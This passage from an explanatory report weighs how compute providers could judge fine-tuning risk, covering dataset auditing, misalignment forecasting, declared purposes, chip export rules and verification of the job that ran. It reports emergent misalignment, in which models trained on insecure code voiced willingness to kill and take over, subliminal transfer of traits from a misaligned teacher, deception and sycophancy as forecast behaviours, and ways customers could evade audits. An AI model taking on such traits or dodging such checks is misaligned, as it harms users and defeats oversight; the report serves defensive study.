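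Using several directions and using several models both helped. A simpler version, which compared only the average safe and unsafe representations, left one of the models complying with 19.3% of requests on one test, against 7.6% for the full method. A provider that used one model's score could also get a different answer by switching models. Between pairs of models, the 20% of examples scored as riskiest overlapped by roughly 60% to 70%, and the rankings of the whole dataset were almost unrelated.

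DataShield is better suited to cleaning a dataset than to scoring a job. It always removes the same share of examples, so it doesn't classify a dataset as safe or a job as malicious. Both datasets in the main tests were benign, and "risk" meant only a loss of refusals, which is one of many ways a fine-tuned model can do harm. For example, a help-desk model could refuse every harmful request on the test and still give dangerous advice about a product.

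Calculating the score also takes computing power. Wu and colleagues took 64 minutes to process about 14,000 examples, so the customer-support dataset would take nearly four hours at that rate. In principle it should take less time, because one pass through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needs about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, a third of what the fine-tuning needs.

### Forecasting a particular behaviour

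*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of predicting a model's behaviour before training. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. For each combination of model, dataset and behaviour, the forecasting question was whether the training would make the behaviour noticeably more common than harmless training would. In the final test, the answer was yes for about 22% of the questions.

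Current language models did badly when the researchers simply showed them a sample of the data and asked for a probability. The 17 models, some much newer than the one in the auditing study, had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing the problem into parts. Their forecaster combines four numbers, all available before training:

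- how often the behaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments
- how consistently the dataset encourages that behaviour, as judged by a language model that can search all the examples
- how strongly the dataset encourages bad behaviour of any kind
- how often the starting model already behaves that way

A simple statistical formula, fitted to the results for weaker models, turns the numbers into a probability. The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on five stronger models and datasets that were not used to fit it. Its accuracy was 69.7% when the researchers balanced the test so that half the answers were yes. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, so a provider could use them for more than ranking.

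This apparently weaker result comes from a different task than the auditing agent's 0.849 from viewing data. The agent had to tell eight suspicious datasets from five benign ones. The forecaster had to predict which behaviour would appear in which model, including cases where a bad dataset had no measurable effect.

The forecaster also flagged individual problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had let through. When Chen and colleagues removed such examples from a public dataset of conversations, models trained on the rest usually chose fewer bad answers on a multiple-choice test. In simulated conversations, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

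That difference matters because multiple-choice tests also supplied the answers that the forecaster learned to predict. The forecaster may be better at predicting test answers than at predicting how a model treats real customers. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, a fiftieth the size of the customer-support dataset. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or data disguised to fool the forecaster.

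### Emergent misalignment

Forecasting is hard partly because a model can learn something much broader than its training examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the first demonstration, from 2025, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, in answers to questions unrelated to code.

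A reviewer who read that dataset could have found the security flaws but nothing about violence. Context also mattered. A similar dataset, in which the insecure code was for teaching, did not have the same broad effect, and Egler and colleagues used it as one of their five benign jobs. A scanner that looked only for flaws in the code might treat the two datasets alike.

Training on insecure code can make a model misaligned, but the effect is less general than the first reports suggested. The original researchers found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on insecure code twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion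 parameters. Three others became misaligned once.

Training on careless medical advice had a much stronger effect, causing misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Part of this may be direct learning, because medical advice is closer to the questions on their test, many of which concern safety and harm. Other groups have also found the effect after training on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned whichever of three datasets they were trained on, although some had behaved much better beforehand.

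Larger models were more susceptible in both the code and the medical experiments. A provider's check of first training a small model on the customer's data and looking for problems is therefore useful but less reliable, because the small model might stay harmless when the large one would not. Chen and colleagues' forecaster made better predictions from reading the data than language models made from the results of weaker models trained on the same data.

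Training settings also affect misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task, would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where insecure code caused it. With GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. A risk score for a dataset is therefore incomplete without the starting model and the settings, and a customer who changes either after the check can make the score wrong.

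*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rates usually used to measure the effect vary with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. In its tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A provider that predicts only an overall rate could therefore miss behaviour, such as deceiving customers, that matters for a particular use.

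### Subliminal learning

An expert can see that something is wrong with a dataset of insecure code. In subliminal learning, however, a model acquires a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. The data comes from another model, the teacher, which has the trait. In the first experiments, in 2025, the teacher produced material such as number sequences, and a second model trained on this material picked up the teacher's preferences, such as a preference for a particular animal.

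*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the main result but finds that the effect varies in strength with the trait, task and model, and is absent in some models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new kinds of task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits also passed through ordinary prose, in accurate paraphrases of unrelated text, even after strict filtering, though the effect was strong for only two of five traits.

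*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect can also fail easily, citing two later studies. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in reinforcement learning, where one model learns from scores that another gives, and established it in 17 of 48 set-ups. They did not detect it when the scoring model had the same preference but came from a different starting model.

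Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, so they are weak evidence about how often dangerous traits spread this way. But Egler and colleagues included a model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned teacher, and checked that it was harmful. Their agent detected this attack less often than any other. When the agent did give it a high score, this was often because the instructions in the data resembled an unrelated trick for getting past safeguards.

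Reading the data more carefully would not solve this problem, because the trait isn't in anything a reader could recognise. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that its method can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the model's performance on its task, though independent groups have yet to confirm this. Until they do, a provider's best evidence may be where the data came from. The provider could ask whether a model generated the examples and, if so, which one. The answer would be most useful if the customer is fine-tuning a close relative of that model.

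### Inspecting the 50,000 examples

Suppose the customer-support company lets the provider inspect its data. A content filter could check every example cheaply. An auditing agent would probably read only a sample, so its findings would depend on how common the harmful examples were. If 1% were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 63% of the time. If 0.1% were harmful, the chance would fall to about 10%. The provider could cover the whole dataset by having a cheaper model summarise it 100 examples at a time, as Egler and colleagues did. This would take 500 summaries.

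The likely result depends on what the dataset contains. Nobody has measured detection rates for these cases, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| What the examples contain | Would inspection before training reveal the risk? |
|---|---|
| Messages that openly trick people into giving up passwords | Very likely |
| A few harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones | Perhaps, if the provider reads the whole dataset |
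| Careless or false advice throughout | The errors, if the reader knows the subject; the wider effects on the model, much less reliably |
| Ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden trait | Almost certainly not |
| Polite, accurate messages in the voice of a bank | No, if the customer plans to impersonate the bank |

The wider effects of training on careless advice are a smaller concern for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier research in which training on bad medical advice led a 32-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, but an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family at most 9% of the time. The direct effect would remain, so a help-desk assistant trained on wrong refund rules would probably still repeat them.

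The openly fraudulent dataset would be easiest to catch, but a check for scam messages could also flag legitimate datasets. A real bank might include scam messages in its training data so that its assistant can warn customers about them. An auditing agent that can read the replies as well as the messages should usually tell the difference, and a human reviewer could quickly settle most of the remaining cases.

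In an earlier example, 15 harmful jobs used the same script as 500 harmless ones. If the agent's results from viewing data carried over, a provider would catch three or four of the 15 and wrongly flag about five of the 500, a clear improvement on reading code. But the agent's figures come from only 13 fine-tunes. The fraud ring could also avoid detection by training on messages that look like genuine ones from a bank's support team. The bank might submit the same 50,000 examples, so the data would not show which of them had sent the job.

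## How much a declared purpose is worth

The bank and the fraud ring differ in how they plan to use the finished model, so the provider has to ask them what it is for, even though both will probably say customer support.

A declaration still has some value, partly because it can supply context that the code lacks. For example, if a university says it is generating toxic molecules to test a toxicity detector, a reviewer can ask to see the detector.

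Declarations also create liability. If a customer lies, the provider can close the account for that alone, without showing that the model hurt anyone. Lying to a government can have heavier consequences. US export regulations, for example, prohibit false statements to officials about an export. These threats matter much less to a fraud ring that pays with a stolen card than to a bank, which has a reputation and assets to lose.

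The provider can also compare the declared purpose with the job itself. For example, a job declared as customer support might request virus data. This check doesn't require the provider to trust the customer, though a careful liar can pass it.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Such a comparison needs a definition of what it means for an action to be "for" a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, propose that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds. They developed this definition for organisations such as hospitals, whose staff may use medical records for treatment but not for gossip. By the same definition, a fine-tuning job is for customer support if the customer runs it as a step towards a help desk, even if the model turns out to be useless. The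 researchers' survey supported the definition as a description of how people ordinarily use the word "purpose".

Their definition gives a test that software can run. An auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the available actions, the probable results of each, and how much each result contributes to the purpose. The auditor can then calculate which plans are best for the declared purpose and check whether the recorded actions could belong to one of them.

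Suppose a customer says it is building a help desk for a bank. The table gives three plans the customer might follow, with invented values for how well each would serve two purposes.

| Plan | Value for running the help desk | Value for defrauding the bank's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Train on support messages, then put the model on the bank's website | 10 | 1 |
| Train on support messages, then have the model text a purchased list of phone numbers | 2 | 10 |
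| Train on satellite photographs, then put the model on the bank's website | 0 | 0 |

The best plan for the help desk and the best plan for fraud start with the same training job. An auditor who sees only that job can't tell which plan the customer is following. The job would also fit other purposes, such as training software to recognise fake bank messages. An auditor could tell the help desk from the fraud by the customer's next step, but that step comes after the job has ended and may happen on somebody else's computers.

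The test is better at rejecting a stated purpose than at confirming one. If a job declared as a help desk trains on satellite photographs, the auditor could reject the declaration, because the best plan for a help desk would not include that training. To confirm a purpose, the auditor would have to rule out every other purpose that the same actions could serve.

Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with steps that contribute nothing to the purpose. This supports treating an unneeded permission as a warning sign, but it also makes the test too strict for honest customers who hastily request more access than they need.

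### Honest mistakes

Research on supercomputers shows how inaccurate declarations can be even when users have little reason to deceive anyone. Users of these shared machines usually have to estimate how long a job will take. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, uses the estimates to fit short jobs into gaps between long ones (backfilling). A low estimate can get a job started sooner, but the scheduler normally stops any job that exceeds its estimate.

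*Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2 with Backfilling* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) reports that these estimates were a poor guide to how long jobs took. To the researchers' surprise, backfilling worked better when users overestimated by a large factor. Jobs that finish early leave gaps that the scheduler can fill with short jobs, so a computing centre may have little reason to insist on accurate estimates.

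Users overestimate partly because they could lose hours of work if the scheduler stopped their job. In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) asked users for a second estimate that would not be used to stop their jobs, and offered a reward for accuracy. About half of the users improved on their first estimate, but average accuracy did not improve substantially. Many users apparently didn't know how long their own programs would take.

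Customers who pay by the hour have more reason to estimate well, so the results may overstate the problem for a commercial provider. The results still suggest caution about treating a wrong estimate as a lie. A customer who asks for eight chips for a week to run a 19-minute job may not have worked out how long it will take.

A provider can measure a job's run time afterwards, but a declared purpose is harder to check. The best evidence on declarations about purpose comes from Apple's app store. Apple requires developers to state which kinds of personal data an app collects and what each is for, using a fixed list of purposes such as advertising and analytics. It shows the answers to users as a privacy label.

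In *Lalaine* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data that the apps' code collected and sent. Errors were common. Some labels left out a type of data, some gave the wrong purpose for collecting data, and some listed one purpose when the app used the data for several.

A developer can make these errors without meaning to deceive. Many apps contain advertising or analytics code from other companies, and the developer may not know everything it collects. A compute customer who builds a job from other people's packages could make the same mistake about what the job sends over the internet. But app developers also benefit from a label that makes their app look more private, so the error rate includes both careless and deliberate errors, and no one can tell from the labels alone how many there are of each.

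The fixed list made the comparison possible. If a label omits advertising and the app sends data to an advertising network, the label is wrong. A general statement such as "for customer support" is much harder to prove wrong. A provider would therefore learn more from a form with specific options, such as "the finished model will send messages to the public" and "the finished model will speak on behalf of another organisation".

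### Comparing a description with a program

Researchers have also used app stores to test automatic comparisons between a program's stated purpose and what it does. Apps come with a public description, and Android, Google's phone software, makes them request permission for sensitive functions such as using the microphone.

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) describes software that searches an app's description for an explanation of each permission the app requests. For example, a sentence saying that an exercise app can share workouts with friends explains why the app requests access to the user's contacts. WHYPER analyses the grammar of each sentence to find actions and objects, then checks whether they match what the permission allows.

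The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 apps and three permissions (contacts, calendar and microphone). Of the sentences WHYPER selected, 82.8% did explain the permission, and it found 81.5% of all the sentences that did. It missed nearly one explanation in five, so an honest app could look suspicious even if its description explained the permission.

These percentages measure only how accurately WHYPER interprets app descriptions. The researchers did not test whether apps with unexplained permissions were more likely to be malicious. A developer may leave out the explanation because it seems obvious or because the description is meant to attract users.

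Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) did test their method on malicious apps, in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*. Their software, CHABADA, compares each app with others that have similar descriptions:

1. It finds the topics in each description from words that tend to occur together, and groups apps with similar topics, such as weather apps.
2. It lists the sensitive functions that each app's code uses, meaning those that require a permission.
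3. It looks within each group for apps that use unusual functions. A weather app that sends text messages stands out, although a messaging app that did the same would not.

The researchers applied CHABADA to more than 22,500 Android apps. In a separate test, it flagged 56% of known malicious apps and about 16% of harmless ones, without having learned from any examples of malicious software. It missed more of the malicious apps when the researchers left out the grouping by description, so the descriptions added information.

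If a compute provider got the same rates (flagging 56% of harmful jobs and 16% of harmless ones) on 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were harmful, it would catch about 11 harmful jobs and flag about 157 harmless ones. Only one flagged job in 15 would be harmful. That is too few to justify refusing flagged jobs automatically, but the flag would still help a provider decide which jobs to examine, because a harmful job would be 3.5 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged.

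A compute provider would probably do worse than CHABADA did, because app developers write whole paragraphs to attract users, while a compute customer may write three words. CHABADA also needs many legitimate programs of the same kind to learn what is normal, and most providers don't have access to their customers' code. Current language models could read descriptions much better than 2014 software, but no one appears to have published a comparable test on compute jobs.

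Deliberate liars would cause a further problem, because the fraud ring's training job would look normal among other customer-support jobs. The malicious apps, by contrast, had to do unusual things in their own code, such as sending text messages from the phone.

### Rules that rely on stated use

Governments have for decades asked exporters who will receive a product and what it is for. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips to China.

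The new US policy on chip exports relies partly on applicants' word. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that applicants must affirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no military users or parties under certain US restrictions will get remote access to the chips. The applicant, as the seller, is promising how other people will behave, which it can investigate but not fully control.

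Two earlier proposals would have applied similar questions to rented computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final version, and the US government has since revoked the executive order that called for the training reports.

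The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, objected to that proposal on privacy grounds. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking them all, so a rule about foreigners could lead it to collect identity documents from everyone. Detailed statements of purpose would add to the problem, because a customer may not want its provider to know about an unannounced product.

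California's legislature passed a bill the same year, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to record a customer's identity and "business purpose" before renting out enough computing to train one of the very large models the bill covered. Operators would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The customer-support job would have been far too small for these requirements to apply.

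### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A US rule now makes some sales of AI chips depend on who will rent them. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, such as Malaysia. On 19 November 2026, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

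The BIS rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency collects comments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027.

The rule requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

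TPP stands for total processing performance. An H100's TPP is its peak speed in the 16-bit format (989.5 trillion operations per second) multiplied by 16, or 15,832. The aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. It takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed the threshold of 12 million, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). A data centre can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among sites that work as a single system.

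The eight chips for the customer-support job are about 1% of the US threshold. A company just above that threshold still couldn't train a frontier model quickly. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the US threshold applies to how much computing power a company can use at once, not the total it uses over time, so a company willing to take longer could train a large model without reaching it.

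In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a chip seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question. According to a note in the rule, BIS expects the seller to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own checks on its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

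According to the same note, BIS counts it as a red flag if a data centre is "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance". The seller is then presumed to know about the prohibited use, and must resolve the red flag before going ahead.

This applies equally to a data centre that is hiding a Chinese customer and to one that merely keeps poor records. It may be unfair to the second, but it gives the operator a strong reason to improve its records. If most honest data centres can then answer, a refusal will be better evidence that something is wrong.

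The note concerns what a data centre discloses to a chip seller, and doesn't require anyone to ask about individual jobs. But in practice a data centre has to get much of the information from its customers, and may also need to know whom their work is for. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads the rule as covering a customer elsewhere in the world that trains advanced models for a company in one of the listed countries, or provides models to such a company. That customer could pass every check on its own ownership.

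Katten, another law firm, therefore recommends in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) getting statements from customers about how they will use the computing, including any model training. It also suggests contracts that forbid restricted use and allow audits, suspension and termination. These contracts would turn a vague statement of purpose into a promise the data centre can enforce.

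One declared use, a "commercial recommender system", removes the rule's licence requirement if the data centre provides the computing only for that system. An example is the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a system that generates new content does not qualify.

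To use the exception, the supplier has to send BIS a report. According to Katten, the report includes the customer's identity, the amount of computing power and the checks performed. Katten also says the rule's introduction contradicts the exception by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, so Katten advises confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

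Because of the exception, a company that wants to train a chatbot has a reason to call it a recommender system. The code could help expose the lie, because a typical recommender learns from records of what people clicked or bought, while a chatbot learns mainly from text. The distinction is less clear when a recommender uses a transformer, as some now do. A reviewer who reads the script for the first job also can't confirm that the company will use the chips "exclusively" for recommendations over the following year.

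BIS deals with this partly by treating a later change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips. If a data centre starts providing computing power for such a use, the change needs authorisation even though the chips haven't moved. A truthful declaration at the time of sale therefore doesn't protect the data centre indefinitely.

The rule's uncertain legal basis could limit it. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously advised that export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. BIS nevertheless maintains that a 2023 restriction already applied when a company from one of the listed countries used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke that restriction to report themselves.

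The National Law Review article also points out that the new control doesn't cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers renting that computing.

Nobody has yet measured how much prohibited use the November rule detects or prevents. Most of the rule depends on who owns a customer, which a data centre can often check in company records. It is harder for the data centre to check whom a model is for and whether a system only makes recommendations. For those questions, BIS relies heavily on reports, continuing duties and the threat of penalties, which work best against companies that expect to stay in business.

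### Vague answers and plausible lies

A provider can't assume that a vague answer is suspicious. Honest customers have little reason to spend time on a form, and some can't say much because their research has no definite use yet. A dishonest customer expects questions and may prepare a better answer than an honest customer would. Language models have also made it easy to write a convincing project description.

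Suppose again that a provider receives 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful, and sorts them by the quality of the customer's answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Customer's answer | Harmless jobs | Harmful jobs | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, and fits the job | 590 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Vague, such as "for customer support" | 370 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Refused, or contradicts the job | 20 | 3 | 13% |
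| All jobs | 980 | 20 | 2% |

In this example, a detailed answer is almost no help in judging risk, because the share of harmful jobs among customers who gave one is close to the 2% that the provider started with. Penalising vague answers would make the score worse, since the customers who gave them were the least likely to cause harm. The useful signal comes from the small group who refused to answer or contradicted themselves. But flagging that group would catch only three of the 20 harmful jobs, and 20 of the 23 flagged customers would be honest.

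The real proportions could be very different, and no provider appears to have published them. They would also change once customers learned how the score worked. If the provider began rejecting contradictory declarations, the more capable fraudsters would make theirs consistent, while honest customers would keep making mistakes. Harmful jobs might then make up a smaller share of the third group.

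A follow-up question can make a declared purpose more informative if an honest answer is easy to give and a false one is hard to support. "Which website will use the model, and who there can confirm the project?" comes closer to this than "What is the model for?" An honest company can usually reply in a few minutes, but a fraudster has to invent a business or persuade someone at a real one to lie.

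The provider could ask such questions only about jobs that already have another warning sign, so that most customers never see them. In the customer-support job, the warning sign might be that the examples are written as if from a well-known bank, while the account belongs to somebody else. This could have an ordinary explanation, such as the customer being a contractor that the bank hired.

The provider could settle that by calling the bank at a number from the bank's own website, not one the customer supplied. If the bank had never heard of the project, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the script, the packages or the data. The fraud ring could avoid a call to the bank by removing the bank's name from the examples and adding it to the model's instructions after training. It could then register a small company and claim the help desk was for that company, and anyone who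 called to check would reach a member of the ring.

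## Checking that the declared job is the one that ran

An accurate risk score is little use if the customer then runs a different job. A customer could submit the customer-support script for scoring, wait for approval, and then, instead of running it, use the eight rented chips to train on something else.

### Whether the job ran and whether it complies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between showing that a declared job really ran and judging whether that job complies with the rules. A developer can fail either test and pass the other. It could declare a harmless dataset and train on a prohibited one, or declare the prohibited dataset honestly and hope nobody examines it.

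The checker also has to rule out undeclared work, both on the chips it knows about and in hidden data centres. Someone who wants to break the rules will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening one does little if another stays weak.

The study is a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It concerns agreements between states that don't trust each other, and jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. A compute provider's task is easier in one way, because it owns the chips and only has to check its customer. But most of its jobs are small, and many of the proposed methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements that could miss a small job.

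Recent technical studies mostly examine whether the declared job ran, or whether the chips did anything else, and leave compliance aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly. It proposes a device that collects evidence about what a data centre computed, and leaves somebody else to decide which computations to permit. The 2026 studies that identify jobs from power use or chip readings have the same limit. Baker and colleagues do cover compliance, but mainly the equipment for running tests confidentially, and they treat writing good rules as a separate unsolved problem. Most of these examples leave compliance aside, but nobody appears to have counted how many studies in the wider literature do.

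The fraud ring benefits from this gap. It has no reason to swap its job after approval, so it would run exactly the job it declared and pass even a perfect check.

### Hashing the files at submission

The easiest check starts when the customer submits the job. The provider, or software on the customer's side, calculates a hash of every file: the script, the settings, the package list, the training data and the starting model. If someone later alters a file, its hash will no longer match.

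A hash reveals almost nothing to someone who doesn't already have a copy of the file. The checker could recognise a public dataset from its hash but could not reconstruct the customer's 50,000 examples. A short settings file is an exception, because the checker could hash every plausible version and look for a match. The customer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

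A modern processor typically hashes about a gigabyte a second, so the 100-megabyte dataset takes a tenth of a second and the 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds. Hashing is a mature method that programmers have used for decades to detect altered files.

A matching hash shows that the customer still has the file it submitted, not that the chips used it. A provider that starts the job itself, as AWS does with SageMaker, can run the same files it hashed, but it also needs to block or hash anything the script downloads later. A customer who rents a bare machine can run whatever it likes, regardless of what it submitted. Similarly, a regulator who doesn't trust the provider can't tell from a matching hash what the provider's machines ran.

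Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic in both directions and sends the checker only the hashes. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for testing. If the operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one of them (1 − 0.999^3,200), however much traffic there was. Optical splitters copy the outgoing signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave, and the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

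The device exists only as a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator would also have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required. Even then, the device would only make it hard to get a hidden job's results out of the building, not directly stop the job from running.

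### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the chip produces a signed record of what it ran, which connects the submitted files to the run. Baker and colleagues outline how this could work:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its system software is an approved version and refuses to run any other (secure boot).
2. The customer loads the job with a declaration of whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model and data will be.
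3. The system software compares the declaration with the code, and with the way data moves while the job runs.
4. The chip signs a certificate with a secret key that the customer can't read. The certificate might state that a certain model came from certain code and data.

If the certificate identifies the files by their hashes, the checker can compare these with the hashes from submission without seeing anything else. The chip could also count the certificates it issues, to prevent a customer from deleting an inconvenient one.

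Parts of this system exist. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have released or announced confidential computing for their AI chips, and developers have published a limited version of the certificates as open-source software. The comparison in step 3 is less advanced. According to Baker and colleagues, reliably identifying the model and data is an open problem when a customer has tried to obscure them.

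Security hardware also has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, so the largest cost of attestation could be replacing insecure chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

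These weaknesses matter most when the operator is a state that could open the chips or collude with their maker. A provider checking a customer keeps physical control of the machines, so the customer would have to defeat the protection through software alone.

### Re-running random parts of a job

A checker can also rerun part of the job and compare the results. During training, the customer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment. The checker later picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, the checker reruns a random sample of the questions.

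The method could also suit some non-AI jobs, which matters for a provider that scores every kind of job. Baker and colleagues mention physics simulations that save their state as they run, and programs that assess many possible drugs one at a time.

Suppose the customer-support job saves 100 checkpoints at equal intervals during its 19 minutes. Repeating five of the intervals would take about a minute and add 5% to the computing. The checker would have about a 97% chance of catching a customer who had used different data in half of the intervals, but only a 5% chance if the customer had done so in just one. Storage would be a bigger burden, because each checkpoint must include the optimiser's records as well as the model for training to continue exactly. At about 100 gigabytes each, the checkpoints would fill ten terabytes.

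A successful re-run shows that the records are consistent, but someone might forge consistent records without doing the training. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest extra tests. For example, the checker could require the training examples to be in a random order that the customer didn't choose, and confirm that each checkpoint has memorised the examples used just before it was saved. Researchers have tried such tests only in limited experiments, and it is unclear which combination would be enough.

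Honest runs may not match exactly, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Of the three mechanisms, re-running exposes the most, because whoever repeats the work needs the code, the data and the model.

### Examining code without exposing trade secrets

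Few companies would hand their code and data to a provider that may also be a competitor, or to a regulator that might leak them. Confidential computing could let a checker test the code and data without reading them. The customer and the checker each send encrypted files to a protected area of a chip. Only a program that both sides have approved can read the files there. The program runs the tests and returns a signed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

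If the two sides can't agree to trust the chips, they could use what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers in a room that both sides guard. The checker supplies and operates the machines, so it can rely on the results. The customer controls everything that leaves the room, including what the staff carry out. The room might also need shielding against radio signals, so this arrangement makes more sense for a treaty than for a 19-minute job.

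With either method, the customer can insist that the only output is "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers would reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about a dataset of 100 million bytes. The customer may still want to see the tests in advance, which could let it prepare files that pass them.

A fixed program could run the tests, but its author would have to foresee every case. A human inspector can follow up on something odd, but will remember any trade secrets they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could follow up in the same way and then have its memory wiped, though they were unsure when agents would be reliable enough.

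Rules about code format could make inspection easier. Baker and colleagues describe a rule that would divide every training script into three functions: one to make predictions and measure their error, one to calculate the gradients, and one to update the parameters. The checker could replace the gradient function with its own version to see whether the results agree, and could require the update function to be short. It would then need to read only the prediction function closely. The rule is a looser version of a restricted job format, since developers could still design their own models.

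Confidential inspection could also improve the risk score by letting a provider check the training data. An auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built could read the 50,000 examples inside the protected area and give the provider only a score. The protection would not make the agent's score more accurate.

A bare score would also be hard to challenge. A reviewer who sees only "fail" can't tell a bank's collection of scam warnings from a fraud ring's scripts, and the customer can't answer an unexplained objection. If the agent could add a sentence or two of reasons, most of these cases would be easier to settle, but less would stay secret.

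### Measuring power and chip activity

A checker can also measure chip activity without reading any files. This is mainly a way to detect undeclared work. Researchers tested three such methods on real chips in 2026. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested another on simulated measurements from a whole data centre.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Test data | Result |
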